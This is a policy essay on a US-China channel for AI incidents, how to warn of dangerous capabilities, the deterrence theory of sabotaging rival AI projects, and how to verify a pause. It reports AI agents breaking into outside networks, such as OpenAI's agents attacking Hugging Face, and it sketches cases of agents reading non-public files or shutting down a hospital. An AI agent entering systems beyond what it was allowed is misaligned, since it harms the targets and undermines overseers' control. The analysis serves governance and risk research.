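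After an honest exchange, both sides would know where each stands in the race, which Emery-Xu and colleagues found most dangerous when a race is highly decisive. A quarterly exchange would also have the same weakness as California's quarterly summaries, because a finding could just miss one exchange and the model could be on sale before the next. Quarterly exchanges could suit routine comparisons, but urgent findings need a separate channel.

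A trusted intermediary, such as an international agency, could receive full reports and pass on only what defenders need. How well it hid the source would depend on how many members could have sent the report. If State A and State C were the only members, State C would know that any report it had not sent came from State A. If there were ten members but only State A, State C and one other had frontier developers, State C could still narrow the source to two states. The agency could hold each report until both rivals had reached the same level, so that neither learned it was behind, but then the state that lacked the capability would get no warning when it most needed one. The agency would also be a target for espionage, because it would hold every member's most sensitive test results.

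An intermediary might work better if it dealt mainly with the companies that make the vulnerable software. They can fix a flaw without knowing whose model found it, and customers in State C would get the same update as everyone else. Someone in State C could still identify the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, so hospitals would have to install the update quickly.

State A could also give its rival something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, a study of technology competition, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes last without an outside enforcer because both sides benefit from keeping it. State A might offer State C early access to software repairs made possible by State A's model if State C promised not to publish the parameters of any model that reached the same level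 of cyber capability. The repairs would make State C's hospitals safer without teaching its developers anything about how to build the model.

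## Automated AI research: a warning that could invite attack

State A could not offer software repairs in return for restraint if its finding concerned automated AI research. Such repairs can help a hospital prepare for a model that breaks into networks, but they would not protect a country from a rival whose researchers have started to work twice as fast.

A lead of this kind may also grow. Suppose State C is four months behind, and State A's developers double their speed while State C's do not. After a year, the gap would be 16 months, measured at the old pace. If State A's developers worked ten times as fast, the gap would exceed nine years. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also use a tenfold speed-up to illustrate an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. They fear that the first state to achieve this could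 gain a "strategic monopoly", a lead so large that the state could impose its terms on everyone else.

That outcome is far from certain. Progress might level off, State C might steal the methods, or its own developers might speed up just as much. But State C would have to choose a response before it knew what would happen. Even without rivalry, it would have reason to worry, because a developer that lost control of the process could endanger people everywhere. The scientists who met in Beijing included self-improvement without human approval among their red lines.

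### How close the developers are

The end point is recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said in June 2026 that AI had not reached that point. The developers measure how close AI is to it in different ways.

On 6 September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents had run for less total time than the humans had worked. But people had to intervene in over half of the successful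 tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

Anthropic uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy) to measure how much of the work its Claude models do. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area.

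To build this index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then studied how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. A foreign government would therefore have to trust a Claude model's ratings of how much Claude contributes. The index also measures how much of the work Claude does, which is a poor guide to the speed of research, because a company could hand a quarter of its tasks to Claude and still wait just as long for its experiments to finish.

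The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is about speed. On 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said that internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration", and that outside testing was consistent with this. The outside testing was limited. METR (2026) had ten working days of access, used five tasks for its capability tests, and said it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold.

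METR then carried out a much deeper study, from 12 August to 29 October, using internal data and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported its conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, again with much uncertainty. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the speed-up was 1.9 times. If four-fifths of that gain came from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The company could be below its threshold on a strict reading of "AI-attributable" and practically at it on a loose one.

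Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, as thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Five days after METR's report came out, Anthropic told the securities regulator that it had crossed the threshold.

| Measure | What counts | Latest position | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research intern | Well-defined tasks of up to a few days, under human direction | Reached in September 2026 | OpenAI |
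| OpenAI, automated researcher | Advancing AI research under human supervision | Target of March 2028 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, automation index | Share of research work that AI "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | Claude models |
| Anthropic, policy threshold | A doubling of the pace linked to AI | Not met on 22 September; declared met on 10 November | Anthropic |
| METR, pace at Anthropic | Speed of improvement compared with 2024–2025 | About 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3 | METR, with company data |

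In September 2026, more than twenty researchers from rival organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a joint paper. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports that the paper includes some tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. That is close to OpenAI's target date, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.

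### Why a state might fight before it falls behind

Political scientists have a well-developed theory of attacks by states that expect to grow weaker. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a rising state can promise to treat its rival fairly, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. The rival may then prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell traced several kinds of conflict to a shift in power so large and fast that the rising state cannot offer its rival enough now to make up for what the rival will lose later.

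In a simple version of Fearon's condition, State C prefers to fight now if

q₁ − k > (1 − δ) + δ(q₂ − k)

where q₁ is State C's chance of winning a war today, q₂ is its chance after State A has pulled ahead, k is the cost of war to State C as a share of everything at stake, and δ is the share of the stake's value that lies after the shift. The left side is what State C expects from fighting now. The right side is the most it can expect from peace, which is to have everything its own way until the shift and then whatever it could still get by threatening war. If k is larger than q₂, the threat is empty and the last term is zero.

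Suppose the stake is worth 100 points, 10 of them in the coming year. State C would lose 10 points by fighting a war, and its chance of winning is 50 per cent now but only 20 per cent a year from now. Fighting today is worth 50 − 10, or 40 points. Peace is worth at most 10 points for the coming year plus nine-tenths of the value of fighting a year later (20 − 10), or 19 points. State C does better to fight now, even if State A gives up everything for a year to avoid war. If State C's chance of winning were only going to fall to 45 per cent, peace could be worth up to 41.5 points, and State A could concede enough to avoid war.

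The result depends heavily on how much harm war would do to State C. If the harm were 50 points, fighting now would be worth nothing and State C would keep the peace however far it expected to fall behind. Two nuclear powers are in roughly that position, which is the best reason to doubt that either would start an open war over an AI project. History also supports that doubt. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

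### How a notification changes the calculation

So far State C has known that the shift was coming. In practice it has only an estimate, which a notification would change.

In the same example, if State A's research does not speed up, State C's chance of winning stays at 50 per cent and peace is worth up to 46 points to it. If the research does speed up, peace is worth 19. When State C puts the chance of a speed-up at 10 per cent, peace is worth about 43 points on average, so it waits. A notice that raises the estimate to 50 per cent lowers the value of peace to 32.5, and State C prefers to fight. It switches from waiting to fighting when its estimate passes about 22 per cent.

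State C would need less certainty to justify sabotage than war. If it expected to lose only 2 points from a cyberattack, counting likely retaliation, and the attack had an even chance of preventing the shift, attacking would be worthwhile at any estimate above about 15 per cent. Sabotage seems a more realistic danger than war, because State C could damage a training run without admitting responsibility.

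The size and speed of the expected shift matter too. A doubling of the pace of State A's developers, with human researchers still in charge, is much less threatening than full autonomy. If a notice refers only to "the automated research threshold", State C has to guess which of the two it means. The race models in the previous section cover whether such news makes a rival hurry, but the rival may instead decide it cannot catch up and turn to force.

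### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states would attack such projects and that the expectation of attack could keep the peace. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can strike first without being destroyed.

In their account, a state that bids for a monopoly threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it keeps control of the AI, the rivals are at its mercy. If it loses control, so is everyone. The rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project before it finishes, and they can do so in stages:

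1. They spy on the developer's staff, devices and buildings.
2. They sabotage the project covertly, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. They openly attack data centres, or the power plants that supply them, with cyber weapons.
4. They bomb the data centres or power plants.
5. They threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state that expects this treatment has less reason to try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the standoff already exists and that governments mainly need to recognise it and keep it stable. They recommend that states make clear how they would respond to each step, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them.

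Under this theory, a notification has two opposite effects. It identifies a target, which makes an attack easier. But a state may hold back from seeking a breakthrough if it knows its rivals will hear of it and respond. The standoff also makes honest reporting less likely, because State A would have little reason to send such a notice voluntarily if it expected sabotage in return.

### Can a rival see the danger in time?

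Critics have questioned nearly every part of this argument, beginning with whether states could detect what they were supposed to deter. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warned that a government watching data centres, chips and electricity use could miss an advance in algorithms. It could also mistake harmless work for a dangerous project and attack without cause. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly finds that an extreme acceleration may be hard either to detect in advance or to rule out.

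Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to provide the information that states don't share. At most companies, they write, one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to give spies access. They add that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they need not rely on spying alone.

The spies could probably get in, but it is less clear that they would learn what they needed to know. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data with the company's permission and still could not say whether the pace of AI development had risen by a third or had tripled. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR regarded those answers as very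 weak evidence, but a spy who saw only the polls might have sent home an alarming report.

### Would sabotage work?

Peter Wildeford's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) contrasts the near-certain destruction of a nuclear exchange with the doubtful results of sabotage. A developer can keep copies of a model in several places and restart a damaged training run. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing, but accepts that deterrence is more likely to slow AI development than to stop it permanently. It also warns that if projects became very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

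Hendrycks and colleagues give part of the reply in their original paper. A data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the project would cost several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still reach it, and a rival could attack it during construction. Their argument also does not require sabotage to have a permanent effect, because they expect the standoff to postpone superintelligence while states work out how to verify each other's projects.

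Their reply is persuasive for projects that depend on one enormous data center. It is weaker if automated researchers make algorithms efficient enough for a developer to continue with fewer chips in scattered places. A rival that foresaw this would have a reason to strike while sabotage still worked, and it would learn from an early notification when to act.

### Where is the line?

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that deterrence needs a line that both sides can recognise, set early enough to leave time for a response. Waiting for fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is probably too late, since the rival may then have only weeks to respond. Answering several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that deterrence can work without a perfectly sharp line, and that governments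 can clarify the line by talking to each other.

Anthropic's experience supports Abecassis. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully autonomous AI research from research that AI only assists, and by their definition Anthropic has not started a recursion. Yet METR found that the pace of progress roughly doubled with people still in charge. In May, reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had warned that the company's argument did not account for substantial acceleration before full automation.

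A line at 26 per cent on Anthropic's index would give early enough warning, but crossing it would be a poor justification for an attack. The developer could also move its score back across the line by changing the questions it asks its rating model. A doubling of speed is a more meaningful threshold, but the company and its outside reviewers took until November to decide whether it had happened. Governments might have to settle for a range in which they consult each other, and reserve their strongest threats for clear evidence that AI research no longer involves people.

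### Attacks on a rumour

If a notice can provoke an attack, State A may be tempted to keep quiet. That could be worse, because State C would then act on what it learned from spies and newspapers. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rumours alone could make a state fear that its rival was about to take the gamble.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that openness does not protect a state whose rival has already made up its mind, or one that has lied so often that nobody believes it. The American and British governments argued that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and working towards nuclear ones. Iraq let United Nations inspectors back in four months before the invasion, and they found no proof of such weapons. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

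In the numerical example, the better policy depends on what State C already suspects. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that State A has automated its research. State C attacks once its estimate reaches 22 per cent, so under complete secrecy it attacks whether or not State A has automated its research. If State A reports 80 per cent of such findings, State C lowers its estimate to about 8 per cent when it receives no notice, as the previous section showed, and waits. It attacks only when it receives a notice, which happens 24 per cent of the time.

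If State C starts with a suspicion of 10 per cent, the result reverses. It never attacks under secrecy, but with reporting it attacks whenever a notice arrives, which happens in 8 per cent of cases.

Secrecy is therefore safer only while nobody suspects anything, which is no longer the case for the leading American developers. Newspapers from India to Argentina reported Anthropic's doubled pace within days. Washington could still hide what unreleased models can do, but rumours about those models are the hardest for a rival to check.

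### Pairing the warning with a pause

If State A sends only a warning, State C learns that it is about to fall behind and has no reason to wait. State A could also say that its developer has slowed or stopped the work, and let someone check.

Slowing down helps in Fearon's model even if State A still ends up just as far ahead. In the earlier example, State C's chance of winning a war fell from 50 to 20 per cent in one year, which no concession could make up for. If the fall took five years, at six percentage points a year, State A could offer enough each year to make peace the better choice for State C. A pause with no agreed pace afterwards would only delay the sudden fall.

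In June, Anthropic proposed something similar between companies. Leading developers in several countries would be able to slow or pause together and verify that the others had done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a later call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary slowdown, but President Trump disagreed with it. The American government is therefore unlikely to attach a pause to a notice soon.

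Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would last. Armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger one, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

OpenAI's records show how hard verification would be. In August it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power used for one kind of training on models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent. Use for other models rose by 17 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. OpenAI's researchers had found other uses for the chips, and the company was not trying to deceive anyone. An inspector who checked only that the Astra work had slowed would have reported a pause, though the total training effort had barely changed. An agreement would have to limit all the computing power that a developer uses for AI research, including the power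 that runs automated researchers.

Outside evaluators could look beyond computing power to the pace of AI development itself, as METR did. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. But before METR's report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what drove the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Readers had to trust METR's judgement, and Chinese officials would have less reason to do so, since METR is an American organisation and Anthropic chose what METR could publish.

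A team chosen by both governments could examine the full evidence on site and report back only a few agreed facts, such as the total computing power in use and whether the pace was above a limit. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting, because a machine can report a verdict and then delete the rest of the evidence. They call the idea speculative. Each side would also have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspector, which would be hard when the dispute is about whether AI systems are getting out of control.

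If State A sends the notice before negotiating inspections, State C will spend the most dangerous weeks knowing about the breakthrough but unable to check whether work on it has stopped. The two governments would do better to agree on the limit and choose the inspectors before either has automated its research, so that inspectors can already be on site when the notice goes out. Until such an arrangement exists, State A could tell State C in general terms that its research is speeding up and, if true, that people still direct it. It could also offer talks on a limit. The message should leave out the names of sites, which would help a saboteur without reassuring anyone.

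## The US-China incident channel of 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither government has published a list of the events that should trigger a message. The two countries have not agreed on a limit for automated research or on inspectors.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Before 2026, American and Chinese officials had held one formal dialogue on AI, in May 2024. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that more than two years had passed without another, despite so many incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should talk about AI again, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed.

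The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, at first spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). By September he was talking about incidents, possibly because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in the meantime.

On 20 September Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where they discussed a channel for AI concerns (eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026)). Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026) described the American idea as a "notification mechanism", through which each side would warn the other once an incident became serious enough. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced the channel late on 25 September, and China published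 its own list of outcomes the next day.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that each country would use the channel to tell the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) from the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said they both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

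The next session of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report. The date comes from that one newspaper, and neither government is known to have announced a result. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Their governments have been quarrelling ahead of that meeting. On 2 December, Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reported that China had accused Washington of misrepresenting China's business climate, after American agencies warned companies about new Chinese regulations. The two presidents also have a trade truce to settle before it expires on 10 January, so they may have little time for the channel.

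### Two versions of the same agreement

The two governments' descriptions are nearly identical, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House version, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
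|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

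According to the White House, the dialogue already existed in September, while China said the two sides had only agreed to create it. But both governments described the channel as something they still had to set up.

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The term usually means a system far more capable than any person, so an official who wanted to avoid sending a message could argue that no such system exists yet. That argument would be weak, because the White House plainly meant AI in general. The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's more careful answer, that China "respects the US side's wording". The Chinese text still uses "AI" throughout.

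The most important word may be "communication", which replaced "notification" in the American proposal. Neither text obliges a government to tell the other anything, but governments can also use a communication channel to ask questions. If a Chinese ministry found an unfamiliar AI agent on its servers, it could ask Washington about it without waiting for a notice. This right to ask seemed the one most worth borrowing from arms control.

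### What is settled, and what is not

The United States and China have settled only that they will have a channel for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. Bessent and He Lifeng have led the talks so far.

**What counts as an incident.** On 26 September, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. Seven weeks later, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether "incident" covered "a stolen model? an AI-enabled intrusion? a market crash?" After the Shenzhen meeting, the newspaper's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the mechanism's scope and how it would work "remain unclear". It also reported that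 the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a mechanism, which is weaker wording than in either official text.

A confidential list of triggers may exist. The two leaders made another AI agreement in Shenzhen without publishing a written version. Bessent said afterwards that they wanted a human involved in any major military action, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Officials could have agreed on the triggers in the same way, although Trump's remark about definitions makes this less likely.

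Bessent runs the Treasury and He Lifeng is responsible for trade talks. According to United Daily News, officials have been preparing the dialogue within the trade consultation process. In the 2024 dialogue, by contrast, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, and China's science ministry and internet regulator were among the supporting agencies (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Finance officials can negotiate a channel, but other people will have to be on call to read malware reports.

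The link to trade also makes the channel easier to break. In August 2022 China cancelled regular talks between the two militaries on safety at sea because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in April 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

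Neither text sets a deadline. In his speech, Bessent offered only prompt notice, which depends on how soon developers report. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network, the company might not have to tell the US government. China's reporting deadlines are much shorter than the American ones, but they seem to be written for companies whose own networks suffer an incident, rather than for a developer whose agent has entered someone else's network.

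Reporting on each country's "own" models, as Bessent put it, is also harder when a model's parameters are public. OpenAI can search its records for what its agents did, but a Chinese developer that has published a model has no record of what strangers do with their copies. Beijing might therefore be the last to learn of an attack it was supposed to report.

### Could the channel carry a capability warning?

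State A's model has broken into a simulated network and harmed nobody. If State A were the United States and State C were China, would this finding belong in the channel?

On a narrow reading, the channel would not cover test findings. Both texts refer to incidents, and the word ordinarily means something that happened outside a test. Bessent's speech supports this reading. According to The Straits Times, he mentioned the alert channel for serious incidents separately from the exchange of testing methods. If the governments had meant test findings to go through the channel, he could easily have said so.

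The broader reading is possible because neither text defines an incident or limits it to an event that has already caused harm. A model that behaves alarmingly during a test has, in a sense, caused an incident. Press reports also described the channel's purpose more broadly than the official wording does. eNCA described a channel for AI "concerns", and The Straits Times wrote in November of sharing information about serious "risks and incidents". Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and an unexplained leap in one side's models could cause one.

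The narrow reading fits the wording better. Washington could still send a capability warning through the channel, much as Russia used a nuclear channel in 2024 to announce a missile that the underlying agreement did not cover. But Beijing would have no grounds for complaint if Washington did not, and neither government could count on receiving such warnings.

Sending test results over an incident line also carries a small risk of misunderstanding. A duty officer who expects news of attacks might read "our model can take over a company network" as a report that the model is doing so. A capability warning would need a different heading and probably a different recipient.

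The dialogue is the more natural place for such findings because it covers risks, but its timetable is a weakness. The leaders agreed to it in May, and officials discussed AI in September and planned to do so again in November. State A's model would be on sale after six weeks, so the finding could easily fall between two meetings.

### What the experts would report

The most concrete proposals come from specialists interviewed by VOA, an American government broadcaster. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thinks a likely trigger for using the channel is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He says each government first needs a domestic system that requires large developers to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on how serious an incident must be to qualify. He also expects the channel to need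 its own technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes.

Triolo is right to put reporting before thresholds, because a threshold is useless to officials who never receive the reports. But his trigger might produce too many messages, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That would keep messages rare enough for people to take each one seriously. It would also exclude a breach like the one at the Medicare portal, even though a similar intrusion into a Chinese ministry could look like American espionage.

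Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, worries about that misunderstanding. If agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, he wrote, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. In such a case, which system the agents entered and how quickly the government explains it matter more than how much damage they did.

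Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, sorts incidents into two categories. The first covers accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and the second covers deliberate attacks using AI. She would want both leaders to hear quickly about any incident affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons, or infrastructure of similar importance. The first category makes hers the only one of these proposals that extends into the laboratory. The second is harder to use between rivals because a government would not report an attack it had ordered, though it could still report criminals who were using one of its country's models.

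The following table applies the three proposals to some invented cases, with an American developer and a Chinese target.

| Case | Triolo: unauthorised access by an agent | Chan: serious harm | Sisson: research accident or deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training, an agent reads non-public files on a ministry's website | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| An agent shuts down a hospital by accident | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it happened during research |
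| Criminals direct a model to rob a bank | Unclear, since people are in charge | Yes, if the loss is large | Yes |
| A model breaks into a simulated network when testers ask it to | No | No | Only if the success counts as unexpected behaviour |

State A's finding is the case in the last row. Only Sisson's scheme might cover it, and only if officials treated surprising ability as a kind of surprising behaviour. They would then again face the problem of choosing a baseline.

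Two other proposals focus more on making talks a habit than on what should trigger a warning. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends a standing body modelled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. They argue that such a dialogue can last if it meets regularly, stays narrow and offers something practical to both sides. The military talks were interrupted in 2022, which shows that these conditions do not guarantee much, but they did resume. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), three specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reached a similar conclusion as the Washington summit ended. In *Before the first AI crisis*, they want the two governments to acquire "a habit of talking" before they need it.

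### Grades instead of a red line

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, prefers a graded approach in which governments would track changes in risk and match them to levels of response, rather than agree on one fixed red line.

Weather services and health authorities already issue warnings in this way. For AI models, an invented version might have four grades:

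1. A model comes close to an agreed threshold in tests. Technical staff exchange a short note at their next regular contact.
2. A model crosses the threshold, or its safeguards fail. The other side receives a notice within 48 hours.
3. A model or agent enters a foreign system without causing serious harm. The two sides speak within a day.
4. An incident is causing serious harm or affects critical infrastructure. Officials call at once and inform both leaders.

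A scheme like this could cover capability warnings without stretching the definition of "incident", because test results would fall into the lower grades. A government would find a low grade easier to admit to than a crossed red line, as with an early-warning threshold, and the recipient would know that it was not expected to take drastic steps such as disconnecting its hospitals.

The drawback of four grades is that the governments could argue about each of the three boundaries between them. A state that wanted to seem cooperative could also report everything at the lowest grade. A single threshold is cruder, but it makes a failure to report easier to prove. Grades seem the better choice for a channel without binding rules, provided that a few events, such as an agent inside a hospital network, always receive the highest grade. A single threshold would be more useful in a binding treaty.

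### Regulation, rivalry and the American lead

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the September results. He said America has an advantage in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought talking could help each government understand the risks.

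Trump's public statements leave little room for anything beyond an incident channel. In September he said that there would be no brakes on AI and that the leading country does not open up its technology, and he put the US lead at a year or more (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). In Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but allowed that the technology has "some bad elements" that people have to watch. An incident channel is compatible with these positions because it restricts no developer. Chan thinks Trump's confidence makes the talks possible, because a president who believes he is ahead has less to fear from them, but considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely.

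Capability warnings would be harder to include in the channel because they reveal where the sender stands in the AI race. American and British testers have already estimated that recent Chinese models are less than a year behind, and dated notices from Beijing would provide further evidence for or against Trump's claim.

China's stated aims are broader. On 28 September, a reporter told foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun that China had favoured wide-ranging cooperation among many countries, while the United States wanted something limited to safety and alerts between particular parties. The reporter said the new arrangement looked more like the American idea and asked whether China was changing its position. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), Guo answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking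 to the United States.

In November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Guo's colleague Mao Ning responded that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles around it (China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026)). By that principle, a warning about a dangerous model should go to every country the model might harm, and a private channel between Washington and Beijing would be at most a first step.

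China also wants to close the gap, and the United States is trying to stop it. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting nevertheless promised more cooperation on AI. Washington had not yet published its own account.

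The dispute over chips gives Beijing a reason to keep capability findings to itself. A notice that a Chinese model had become very good at breaking into networks would strengthen the argument in Washington for tighter export controls. Incident reports carry some of the same risk. Bessent has already blamed a Chinese model for an attack on French shops, and a Chinese official who reported a similar attack would support his case. Honest reports might be more likely if both governments agreed not to use each other's notices to justify sanctions or export controls, but neither has publicly proposed this.
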